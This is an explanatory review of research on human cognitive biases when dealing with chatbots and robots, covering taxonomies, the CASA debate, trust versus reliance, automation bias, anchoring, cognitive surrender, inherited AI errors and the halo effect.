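# Human cognitive biases in dealing with chatbots and robots: a taxonomy and the evidence for each

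## Cognitive biases, trust and reliance: definitions and a taxonomy

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgment, memory or choice from a stated standard of correctness. Psychologists have catalogued these errors since the 1970s, mostly by watching how people deal with other people, products or short written puzzles. Many people now also deal with chatbots, which are programs that converse in text or speech. Since late 2022, chatbots have usually run on a large language model, an AI system that learns from text to produce fluent answers to almost any request. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers) want to know which of these errors people also make with chatbots, and how the errors affect people's trust in them. They ask similar questions about robots, which also have physical bodies.

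### What makes an error a bias

A cognitive bias is a pattern of errors that lean the same way across people and occasions. Dimara, Franconeri and colleagues (2018), in *A Task-based Taxonomy of Cognitive Biases for Information Visualization*, cite five criteria from the psychologist Pohl: a bias deviates reliably from reality, occurs systematically, occurs involuntarily, is difficult or impossible to avoid, and stands out from the normal course of thought. One of their examples is the framing effect. When asked to choose a program against an unusual disease, people preferred a "33% chance of saving a life" to a "66% chance of death", although both phrases described the same program.

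A heuristic is a simple rule of thumb for judging or choosing that often works but sometimes produces a bias. In the 1950s Herbert Simon argued that people use such shortcuts because they have too little time, information and computing power to work out the best choice every time. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman later showed that some shortcuts bias judgment in a predictable direction. Taking a fluent answer for a correct one is a shortcut of this kind, and it works well as long as people who speak fluently about a subject tend to know it. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, a position paper without new data, put fluency first among the cues that make people trust a chatbot. The shortcut is much less useful with a language model, which can be just as fluent when it is wrong.

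To call something a bias, one has to say what the right answer would have been. An optical illusion can be checked with a ruler, but judgments and choices can't be measured this way, so researchers usually take the standard from a theory, such as the laws of probability or expected utility theory, under which people should choose the option with the best average outcome. Dimara and colleagues point out that not everyone accepts these theories and that new ones may replace them. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer disputes that a norm of rationality always exists and regards heuristics as a fast and sensible way of deciding, as Boonprakong, Tag and colleagues (2025) recount in *How Do HCI Researchers Study Cognitive Biases?* A rule that fails in a laboratory puzzle may work well in ordinary life, where careful thought takes time.

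The dispute matters in practice for research on chatbots because the standard for judging a bias changes from one bias to the next. Advice can often be checked against a correct answer, and a memory against the event itself. The price someone puts on a thing they helped to make has no outside answer, so experimenters compare two groups that differ only in something that ought not to matter, and call any difference in price a bias. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that this factor ought not to matter.

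### Twenty biases in five stages

By common estimates, psychologists have named between 180 and 200 cognitive biases, though not all have experimental support. In *BIASeD*, Gulati, Lozano and colleagues (2022) narrowed the list for people who design AI systems. They divide human interaction with the world into five stages: a person receives information in some form (presentation), makes sense of it (interpretation), assigns value to things (value attribution), remembers them (recall) and chooses (decision). For each stage, they picked four biases based on the amount of evidence for each and its relevance to AI.

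| Stage | Bias | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Decoy effect | Switch preference between two options when a deliberately worse one joins them |
| Presentation | Framing effect | Value the same fact differently when the wording changes |
| Presentation | Anchoring | Stay too close to the first figure or answer they have seen |
| Presentation | Pseudocertainty effect | Misjudge how certain an outcome is when a decision has several stages |
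| Interpretation | Conjunction fallacy | Rate two events together as likelier than one of them alone |
| Interpretation | Base rate fallacy | Ignore how common something is in general |
| Interpretation | Gambler's fallacy | Let past results sway their forecast of independent future ones |
| Interpretation | Hyperbolic discounting | Choose an immediate reward over a later one |
| Value attribution | Halo effect | Let one good trait raise their judgment of unrelated traits |
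| Value attribution | IKEA effect | Value a thing more because they helped to make it |
| Value attribution | Risk aversion | Avoid a risky option even when its expected value is higher |
| Value attribution | Social desirability bias | Answer or behave so as to look good to whoever is asking or watching |
| Recall | False memory | Misremember an event, depending on the questions they hear about it |
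| Recall | Self-reference effect | Remember best what affects them directly |
| Recall | Serial-position effect | Remember the start and end of a list better than the middle |
| Recall | Peak-end rule | Judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end |
| Decision | Status quo bias | Prefer choices that leave things as they are |
| Decision | Shared information bias | Discuss in groups what every member already knows |
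| Decision | Naive allocation | Divide resources equally, whatever the options are worth |
| Decision | Take-the-best heuristic | Decide by the first cue that separates two options |

An AI can play three roles in this process. It can be something people perceive and judge, such as a chatbot or a robot. It can be an assistant that helps them process information or decide. Or it can be an observer that models their behaviour and gives feedback without taking part in the decision. One system may fill several roles at once. A patient who asks a chatbot about a rash, for example, forms an opinion of the chatbot and also takes its advice. The role determines which judgement a bias distorts. A halo effect distorts the patient's opinion of the chatbot, while anchoring on the chatbot's first suggestion distorts their judgement of the rash.

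*BIASeD* is a theoretical paper, and its list of biases is a research agenda. On the halo effect, Gulati and colleagues asked whether people who see one good trait in a chatbot or robot assume it has others, or whether the effect does not apply because people see machines as single-purpose tools. They also asked whether people give socially desirable answers to a chatbot. They reported no findings with AI on either question. For the framing effect, they cited earlier studies in which framing altered people's decisions and trust when they worked in a team with an AI.

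Gulati and colleagues also use "bias" and "heuristic" interchangeably, so their list of errors includes take-the-best, a rule of thumb that often works. It also includes risk aversion, which is an error only by the standard of expected value. A person who cannot afford to lose may reasonably turn down a good bet. The list omits automation bias, the one bias whose definition requires a machine. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary information, even when that information is correct.

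### Sorting by task, and the trouble with names

Most older taxonomies sort biases by their supposed cause. Because psychologists do not agree on the causes, Dimara and colleagues sorted biases by experimental task instead, and Gulati and colleagues also avoided sorting by cause. Dimara's group started with 176 biases from a Wikipedia page, looked for a reliable experiment behind each one, dropped 21 for which they found no source, and added a few that the page had missed. The resulting 154 biases fall into seven categories: estimation, decision, hypothesis assessment, causal attribution, recall, opinion reporting and a residual group. For instance, judging the likelihood of a heart attack is an estimation task, and choosing a health insurance policy is a decision task.

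Sorting biases by task requires fewer assumptions about their causes. Gulati and colleagues place anchoring under presentation, which suggests that the problem lies in how information is presented. The category "estimation" records only that people in a typical anchoring experiment estimate a number. It also identifies what an experimenter should measure. Unlike the task categories, the five stages show where in a person's thinking an AI might intervene. Both kinds of information are useful for research on chatbots and robots, and a researcher can report both.

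Neither scheme helps when researchers do not say which bias they are testing. Boonprakong and colleagues reviewed 127 articles from January 2010 to May 2024 on cognitive biases in human-computer interaction. Twenty of the articles used only "cognitive bias" or an equivalent general term. In 22 instances, a bias had no clear definition. The reviewers counted 99 different terms, which they reduced to 92 biases by merging synonyms, and found "bias", "effect" and "heuristic" used for the same thing. Searching titles and abstracts in the field's main digital library returned only 31 records, so they had to search full texts.

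Most of the articles did name a bias, so the complaint applies to a sizeable minority. Coverage is a bigger gap for this report. Confirmation bias, the habit of seeking and favouring what fits one's beliefs, appeared in 45 articles, partly because the reviewers used it as a search term, and anchoring in 21. Only seven articles dealt mainly with robots and other autonomous systems. Pareek, Boonprakong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding, Mitigating, and Leveraging Cognitive Biases to Calibrate Trust*, still saw no common standard for studying these biases.

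### Computers as social actors, or machines under other standards

Whether people show the same biases towards a machine as towards each other depends on how they regard the machine. In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and colleagues ran a long series of experiments and concluded that people apply to computers the social rules they apply to one another, an approach they called "Computers Are Social Actors", or CASA. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, described this behaviour as mindless, as when users apply gender stereotypes to a computer out of habit. According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), people also favoured a computer on their own team, and did such things even while denying that a computer deserved social treatment. If CASA is right, most biases between people should carry over to chatbots more or less intact, because people act out of habit without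 considering whether the other party is human.

The classic case is the politeness experiment of 1994. A computer presented students with 20 facts about American culture, tested them on 12 questions and then displayed praise for its own teaching. Ten students rated the session on the same computer, and ten did so on an identical one in another room. The average ratings were 5.6 and 4.5, respectively. People tend to soften criticism when they give it face to face, and the students who used the same computer seemed to do the same for the machine.

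Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people, following the original scripts. The average was 5.7 in both groups. Heyselaar concluded that people respond socially to technology only while it is new. The data don't establish this, because the replication included no new technology for comparison. Participants may also have assumed that the two computers shared a network, and been polite to both. Still, Reeves and Nass had maintained that everyone responds socially to computers, automatically and regardless of experience, and that claim no longer looks tenable for politeness to desktop computers. Whether it holds for chatbots remains an open question. *The User-In-Context Framework* notes that the CASA experiments typically used a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules, whereas current chatbots adapt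 to the user and can carry information from one conversation to the next.

CASA differs from anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to something that is not human. Reeves and Nass used that word only for a conscious belief that the machine has such traits, and held that the CASA effect required no such belief. Later researchers distinguish mindful from mindless anthropomorphism and measure both with questionnaires. *The Influence of Anthropomorphic Cues on Patients' Perceived Anthropomorphism* reports an experiment on health care chatbots in which humanlike wording raised the mindful score (natural, conscious, lifelike) from 3.76 to 4.83 and the mindless score (likable, sociable, friendly) from 4.57 to 5.60. The second scale may not measure anything mindless, since a person can consciously judge that a message is friendly.

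Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, give reason to expect the opposite. They gave 5,904 people in the United States written scenarios, randomly assigning them to versions in which either a human or a machine did the same thing. People judged the humans by their intentions and the machines by their outcomes. They judged machines more harshly when someone was physically harmed, and humans more harshly when the act was unfair. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) examines whether the difference arises from how much agency and experience people perceive in a machine. If people apply different standards to machines from the start, a bias that depends on reading another person's character or motives may weaken or take another form with a machine.

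These scenarios concern moral judgment, and the participants read about machines rather than interacting with them. Some of the effects are also fragile. In an earlier experiment, other researchers found that people blamed a human for diverting a runaway train to kill one person instead of four, but blamed a robot for failing to divert it. When Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 participants, they found only a slight, statistically non-significant difference in the same direction.

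A more direct test compares people who deal with a machine with people who deal with a human in the same task. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, pooled 468 effects from 146 such studies. They included only studies in which the human and the artificial partner performed equally well. People behaved less generously towards the artificial partner and felt less moral concern for it. They also rated it as less competent, less likeable and less responsible for what it did. Trust, task performance and willingness to adapt to the partner, which includes taking advice, were broadly similar.

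Each expectation therefore holds for part of human behaviour. People seem to work with a machine much as they work with a person, though they see it less as a person. If so, biases in taking advice should transfer to machines more readily than biases that depend on caring what the other party thinks. This is an inference from averages, and results for subjective trust and impressions of the partner varied widely between studies. Zhou and colleagues also ended their literature search in February 2024, little more than a year after chatbots built on large language models came into wide use. In addition, people who trust two partners equally may not make equal errors with them.

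### Trust, reliance and the counting of errors

Trust is an attitude, the willingness to depend on a system because one expects it to do well, while reliance is the behaviour of following the system's advice or leaving the task to it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, explain how a person's trust may not match their reliance. Someone may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, without ever checking its advice, and someone else may have to use a system they distrust. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence about what people will do.

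Overreliance means following the system when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both are easy to count when the experimenter knows the correct answers, but the counts don't show whether the user did better with the system than alone. For example, if the AI answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and the user alone would answer 60 correctly, a user who always follows the AI commits 20 cases of overreliance but still gets 20 more answers right than by working alone.

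Might a little scepticism have helped? Only if the user can tell good advice from bad. Suppose they cannot, and follow the AI in a randomly chosen share *p* of the questions. The expected number of correct answers is then

80*p* + 60(1 − *p*) = 60 + 20*p*,

which rises all the way to *p* = 1. A user who follows the AI in 80% of cases accepts wrong advice 16 times instead of 20, and ends up with 76 correct answers instead of 80. Overreliance has fallen and so has the score. Heavy reliance is therefore not in itself proof of bias.

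How much better the user could do depends on how much the two sets of mistakes overlap. If the AI and the user err independently, the 100 questions divide as follows.

| User alone | AI | Questions | Outcome of always following | Overreliance by final answer? | Did the advice change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 48 | Right | No | No |
| Wrong | Right | 32 | Right | No | Yes, for the better |
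| Right | Wrong | 12 | Wrong | Yes | Yes, for the worse |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Wrong | Yes | No |

A user who could always tell good advice from bad would take the AI's advice in the 32 questions where it helps and refuse it in the 12 where it harms, and so answer 92 correctly. Only those 12 of the 20 cases of overreliance lead to a worse answer, because in the other eight the user would have been wrong anyway. Even the 12 don't necessarily show bias. When the two disagree, the AI is right 32 times out of 44, so it is reasonable for a user who knows nothing more about the question to defer to it. Showing bias requires further evidence, such as that the user had contrary information and ignored it.

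Researchers do not agree on how to score such cases. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies since 2018 with objective measures of appropriate reliance, which means following good advice and rejecting bad advice. Ten score only the final answer, and so count all 20 cases above as overreliance. Another ten follow a method from 2023 that leaves out questions on which the user and the AI agreed from the start. They report how often people switched to correct advice after making a mistake, and how often they kept a correct answer despite wrong advice. The user who always follows the AI would score 100% on the first measure and zero on the second, which is far more informative than "20 cases of overreliance". The remaining two studies assess whether the AI's influence helped or harmed, so overreliance there can be an improvement, and a user who replaces a wrong answer with the AI's correct one shows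 "beneficial over-reliance".

Experimenters can observe a change of mind only if people answer once before they receive the advice, and 20 of the 22 studies used such a procedure. People who ask a chatbot a question often have no answer of their own yet, so the procedure may not accurately measure how much they rely on it in daily life. Participants were laypeople or online crowd workers in 20 of the 22 studies, and seven studies used a simulated AI.

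### Four questions to ask of every bias

1. Is the bias well established between people? If an effect is doubtful there, its absence with a chatbot reveals nothing about chatbots. The politeness result rested for decades on two groups of ten students.
2. Has anyone measured it with an AI? An argument that a bias ought to appear with chatbots is a prediction, however often other papers cite it.
3. Did the experimenters compare the AI with a human or a plain source? A person who accepts a false statement from a chatbot might accept it just as readily from a colleague or a printed page. Without that comparison the error may have nothing to do with AI.
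4. Did behaviour change, or only ratings? Someone can call a chatbot trustworthy and ignore its advice, or call it unreliable and follow it.

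## Following wrong advice: automation bias and anchoring

Heavy reliance on a machine does not by itself prove automation bias, so experimenters need cases in which the advice is wrong and the person has a reason to doubt it, or at least can decline to answer. They create these cases by choosing questions the AI can't answer or by secretly instructing it to give wrong answers.

### Questions that the AI gets wrong

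*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Participants could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank, and some could also ask a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, about each question.

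The researchers picked details so minor that they rarely appear in online text, which such models mostly learn from. Step 3.5 Flash still produced fluent answers, but almost all were wrong. For instance, one answer was that Monica drives a Fiat 500, when her car is a blue Toyota Aygo. People who stop saying "I don't know" when they use an ordinary chatbot may have learned the right answer. Here they saw almost no right answers, so better information can't explain a change in their behaviour. The design therefore separates the effect of seeing an answer from the effect of its being correct.

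In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with it declined 6%. The tool had failed on about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored answers from the same model. This time the figures were 44% and 3%. Three further studies paid half of the participants 10 cents for each correct answer, deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, and paid nothing for declining. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

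| Study | Payment for accuracy | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
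| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the three later studies, the share of correct answers without payment was 27.5% for people on their own and 9.2% for people with the AI. Average confidence, which only Study 2 measured, rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a scale of 0 to 100. Study 2 asked about confidence after every question, which may have encouraged guessing and would explain why so few people declined to answer.

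In Study 3, without payment, the group with the AI gave 47 more wrong answers per 100 questions than the group without it, 30 fewer "I don't know" responses and 17 fewer correct answers. Most of the additional errors thus replaced "I don't know" responses, but more than a third replaced correct answers.

Payment made people somewhat more careful. In Study 3, which displayed the payment rule next to each question, paid participants consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants. They also declined to answer more often and answered more questions correctly. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of payment on how often people said "I don't know", but found no significant sign of this in any of the three studies. Paid participants with the AI still answered too often. Under the payment rule, an answer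 was worth giving only if it was more likely to be right than wrong. In Study 3, paid participants without the AI were right on 46% of the questions they chose to answer, close to the break-even point, while those with the AI were right on 17%. By the same rule, the average loss over six questions was 3 cents without the AI and 36 cents with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that this behaviour can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The tool was unreliable, but participants had little way of knowing that because they got no feedback on their answers. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also got the question about Monica's car wrong, but they were often right on the other five, so someone used to such chatbots had reason to expect a correct answer. The experiments also had no human adviser or printed source for comparison, and a stranger's note with the same wrong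 answers might have had a similar effect.

Experiments in which the advice is nearly always wrong can't measure the net effect of ordinary use either, because such advice can only do harm, however sensibly people treat it. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether "I don't know" answers would become as rare with an AI that is usually right.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used an assistant that was wrong about half the time, so they could measure both the gain from good advice and the loss from bad. They define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny and letting it replace one's own reasoning. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which people hand part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but keep thinking.

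Their participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone, and 238 could open a chat with GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. Hidden instructions made the model give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. It briefly justified each answer.

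People opened the chat on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave the model's answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong. People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chat solved 71.0% when the model was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, including puzzles on which they never opened it. Their average confidence was 77%, against 65% for people who worked alone, and those who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident.

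The 79.8% figure overstates the model's influence. The wrong advice was an answer that already tempts people, so some of those counted as following it would have given it without help. People also chose when to open the chat, and may have done so mainly when they were stuck. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, because Shaw and Nave assigned people to the two groups at random.

The experiments also did not observe surrender directly. Shaw and Nave count a case as surrender if the participant opened the chat and gave its wrong answer, and as offloading if the participant rejected that answer and gave the correct one. By this count, 73% of the cases with wrong advice across their three experiments were surrender and 20% were offloading. A participant who thought hard about the model's justification and found it convincing would count as having surrendered. Shaw and Nave also propose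 that AI forms a third system of thought beside intuition and deliberation. *Before You Think* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues, 2026) rejects that theory in its present form and favors a rival one called System 0. The measured changes in accuracy do not depend on which theory is right.

Participants who trusted AI more opened the chat and followed wrong advice more often. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to accept a wrong answer once they had seen it. People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, also did better on the puzzles with wrong advice, but mainly because they opened the chat less. Once they had opened it, they were not reliably better at rejecting its errors. In the second experiment, trust in AI still predicted who would follow the model's advice, but intelligence and need for cognition did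 not.

In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave participants 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy with and without the AI, but the gap in accuracy between good and bad advice stayed about the same. In the third experiment, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. This group rejected 42% of the wrong answers they saw in the chat, compared with 20% in the control group. They had not just become more suspicious but better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because they also accepted right answers slightly more often.

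That group got both money and feedback, so the experiment can't show which helped. Other results suggest it was the feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they sided with a model that had been consistently right in 67% of cases and one that had been consistently wrong in 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48% respectively, so people had learned nothing useful about the model's reliability.

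Feedback may help less when it comes late or when several systems share the work. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people played a naval battle game with one AI adviser for attack and another for defence. The players saw a running score, but the consequences of each decision unfolded over several turns. After a bad game they often blamed the wrong adviser and changed decisions that had little to do with the loss.

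### Deferring to the source or staying near the first answer

Automation bias and anchoring can lead to the same mistake. Someone with automation bias accepts a wrong figure because a machine gave it. Someone who anchors stays near the figure because they saw it first, and might do the same if it came from a colleague or a roulette wheel. Telling people how often the AI errs should help if they defer to the source, but if they anchor, making them commit to their own answer before they see the AI's should help more.

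*Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), an early study by Rastogi and colleagues of anchoring on AI advice, used a method that cannot separate anchoring from automation bias. In its first experiment, 47 people predicted whether students would pass or fail a class, using ten facts about each student and an AI's prediction. The experimenters told participants that the AI was 85% accurate and chose 15 practice cases on which this was true. In the main test, where the AI's accuracy was 58.3%, the experimenters reversed some of its correct predictions. On the reversed cases, participants disagreed with the AI 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

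The researchers interpret this as anchoring followed by adjustment, in which people start from the AI's answer and need time to move away from it. But they measured anchoring as agreement with the AI, which can also come from trusting it. People with only 10 seconds to read ten facts also have less evidence of their own, which is a good reason to rely on the AI.

The paper's own model of a rational decision-maker makes the problem clearer. It builds on Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. In simplified form, the odds that a student passes are

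*E*ᵃ × *A*ᵇ × *P*ᶜ,

where *E* is the strength of the person's own evidence for a pass, *A* is the strength of the AI's prediction as evidence, and *P* is the odds before any evidence. A rational person gives all three their proper weight, so that *a*, *b* and *c* equal 1. Anchoring on the AI means that *b* is greater than 1.

Suppose a participant's own evidence and prior odds make failing three times as likely as passing, so that *E* × *P* is 1/3, and the AI predicts a pass. If the AI is right 85% of the time for both kinds of student, *A* is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. The odds of a pass are then 5.7/3, or 1.9, so the participant should follow the AI. At the AI's true accuracy of 58.3%, *A* is only 1.4 and the odds of a pass are below one half, so the participant should reject the prediction. A participant who followed it would have given it the right weight for the accuracy that the experimenters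 had stated and demonstrated. A high rate of agreement therefore doesn't show that *b* exceeds 1.

Experimenters can tell the two biases apart by changing the supposed source of the same advice, or by changing the order of presentation while keeping the source the same. Glickman and Sharot (2024) changed the source in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Their participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. They then saw an answer from either an AI that leaned towards "sad" or another person, and could change their own. The experimenters labelled each source truthfully for some participants and falsely for others.

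Participants who saw other people's answers became more biased towards "sad" when the answers were labelled "AI", but not when they knew the answers came from people. The AI's answers increased the bias under either label, but more when participants knew they came from an AI. The label changed the effect of the same kind of answers, which is evidence that participants deferred to the source. The answers themselves also mattered, because the AI's were more consistent and leaned further towards "sad" than people's.

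Anchoring on the AI can't explain these results, because participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. Any anchoring would have been on their own judgement. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched in only about a third of cases. Earlier research on human advisers found similar caution, with people typically moving only about a third of the way towards the advice they received, according to Marcoccia and colleagues. In the film experiments, the AI's answer was available before people had written any of their own, and they adopted it far more readily. This difference is consistent with anchoring, but the tasks also differed in almost every other respect. Neither Marcoccia's group nor Shaw and Nave varied the order of advice and answer, so their results may combine automation bias and anchoring.

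Jones and colleagues compared the model with human advisers in their fourth experiment, also after participants had answered alone. People sided with the model in 83% of cases and with a human adviser in 65%. However, the model and the humans wrote their own arguments, so people may have sided with the model more often because its arguments were better. Beliefs about the source do seem to matter. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming in which people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were more likely to accept its advice. This is a correlation, and good experiences with ChatGPT could have led people both to hold those beliefs and to accept its advice.

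### Checking an AI's work and forgetting base rates

Many people now check AI output and correct its mistakes. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports against the tables in those reports. Some participants only had to flag errors, while others also had to supply the correct value. Those who had to supply corrections accepted more wrong figures.

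The extra work alone made it more tempting to ignore errors, which is enough to explain this result without trust in the machine or anchoring. Beck and colleagues took the idea from survey research, where people who check how an answer has already been classified also tend to save themselves effort. Someone reviewing a colleague's draft might well do the same.

Participants' attitudes to AI and automation, measured by a questionnaire a week before the task, predicted performance better than age or other demographic factors did. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect, which again suggests that money without feedback achieves little.

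The reviewers could at least look up the right figure in a table. A diagnosis is harder to check, and people's own errors can make an AI's errors harder to notice. One such error is base rate neglect, or the base rate fallacy. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with breast cancer screening. Suppose 1% of the women screened have cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, but so do 99 of the 990 healthy women. Only 8 of the 107 women with a positive result, or about 7%, have cancer. Even doctors often estimate a much higher percentage.

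An AI can acquire a similar fault from its data. If its developers train it on records from a dengue outbreak, it will diagnose dengue too often. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 laypeople decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Each participant worked with one model trained on balanced data and another trained on data with too many dengue cases. The unbalanced model made it harder for people to tell when to follow the advice, and it strengthened their own neglect of base rates. With the balanced model, they got better over time at judging when to rely on the advice. Someone who forgets that dengue is rare lacks the most obvious reason to question an AI that keeps suggesting it. The experiment was small, and it did not test whether a biased human adviser would have the same effect.

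### Errors that outlast the AI

Glickman and Sharot focused on how people's own first answers changed over time, more than on whether people switched to the AI's answer. First, 50 people judged 53% of the sets of faces to be more sad, although the true share was exactly half. An image-recognition network trained on those judgements then classified 65% of new sets as more sad. The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy, and classifying doubtful cases as "sad" helped it match them.

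A new group of people then worked with this network for 300 trials. They judged 49.9% of the sets to be more sad before working with it, 50.7% in the first block of trials with it, and 61.4% in the last block. They gave these answers before seeing the AI's response to the same faces, so they had learned its bias and were applying it themselves. Glickman and Sharot expect small errors to snowball if this loop from people to machine and back continues, but the experiment did not train another network on the more biased answers.

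Their participants still had the AI available between answers, but *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested what happens once it is gone. In three experiments, people classified medical images with the help of a biased AI, then continued without it and kept making the same kinds of error. Vicente and Matute had invented the disease and used a simple rule. A tissue sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, or the reverse for half of the participants. People could apply this rule well without help, and the AI's mistakes were easy to see.

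This fits the definition of automation bias more closely than the film questions do, because people looking at a sample full of light cells had evidence against the AI's answer, and those who followed the AI went against that evidence. Someone who can't remember a uniform has no such evidence. For real clinics, Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues, in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI's predictions.

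*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments on whether a warning prevents this. Participants classified 60 images with the AI and then 25 alone. In the first experiment, with 175 students, some read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. The two statements are equivalent, but the one about errors did more to reduce both the acceptance of wrong advice and the errors people later made alone. In the second, a general warning that AI systems can be mistaken or biased also helped. Whether the AI's mistakes were false alarms or missed cases made no significant difference.

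The third experiment added a group who read the warning but never had an AI. They made fewer errors than the people who had one, so the warning reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. The test was short, with only 25 images, and the inherited errors might fade if people continued the task for weeks without the AI or learned the correct diagnoses.

### When deferring is reasonable

Several of the researchers accept the obvious objection to all these experiments, that people should defer to an adviser who is usually right. Marcoccia and colleagues write that following AI advice is usually rational. Glickman and Sharot say the same of learning from an AI one believes to be superior, and in their work an accurate AI improved people's judgements. Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender "not inherently irrational". Shaw told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to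 "cognitive surrender," study finds*, that the key issue is whether people know when the AI is helping them think and when it is thinking for them.

Shaw and Nave's own figures support the reply more strongly than their choice of words suggests. If the AI is right on a share *q* of the puzzles, the expected accuracy of people with access to it is

71.0*q* + 31.5(1 − *q*) = 31.5 + 39.5*q* per cent.

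This equals the 45.8% that people scored alone when *q* is about 0.36. An assistant that was right on only four puzzles in ten would therefore have raised the average score. The one in the experiment was right on about half and raised it to 51%. The calculation assumes that people would treat a better or worse assistant the same way, which they might not, and it applies only to these puzzles, on which people do badly alone. In the film experiments, the AI was hardly ever right, so access to it could only lower the score.

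Whether deference is reasonable therefore depends on who is more likely to be right about the particular question. In Vicente and Matute's tissue task, people could do well by looking at the image, so they would have done better to ignore an adviser that was wrong one time in five. When people ask a chatbot open questions, they seldom know how its accuracy compares with their own, and its record on other subjects may mislead them. Their confidence doesn't help them much either. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people with access to the AI were on average about as sure of their answers when it was wrong as when it was right.

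## Judging the whole from one good trait: the halo effect

In the halo effect, one good trait raises people's judgments of unrelated traits. People who can't tell how accurate a chatbot is can still tell whether it is friendly, fluent or pleasant to look at. If the halo effect applies to chatbots, these people will take friendliness as a sign that the answers are correct.

### The teacher with two manners

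In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed each of 118 psychology students one of two filmed interviews with the same teacher, a French-speaking Belgian with a fairly strong accent in English. In the warm version, he enjoyed class discussion and seemed to respect his students. In the cold version, he set weekly quizzes because he did not trust students to do the reading. The students rated how much they would like him as a teacher, and how appealing or irritating they found his looks, mannerisms and accent.

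On an eight-point scale, students' liking for the teacher averaged 5.48 in the warm version and 3.18 in the cold one. Most students who saw the warm version found his looks and mannerisms appealing, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. His accent divided the first group about evenly, while the great majority of the second group disliked it. The teacher might have smiled more in one interview, so Nisbett and Wilson showed the films without sound to 34 other students. These students' ratings of his looks and mannerisms hardly differed between versions. The evidence on the accent is weaker, because he might have softened it in the warm version and the silent films couldn't test for that.

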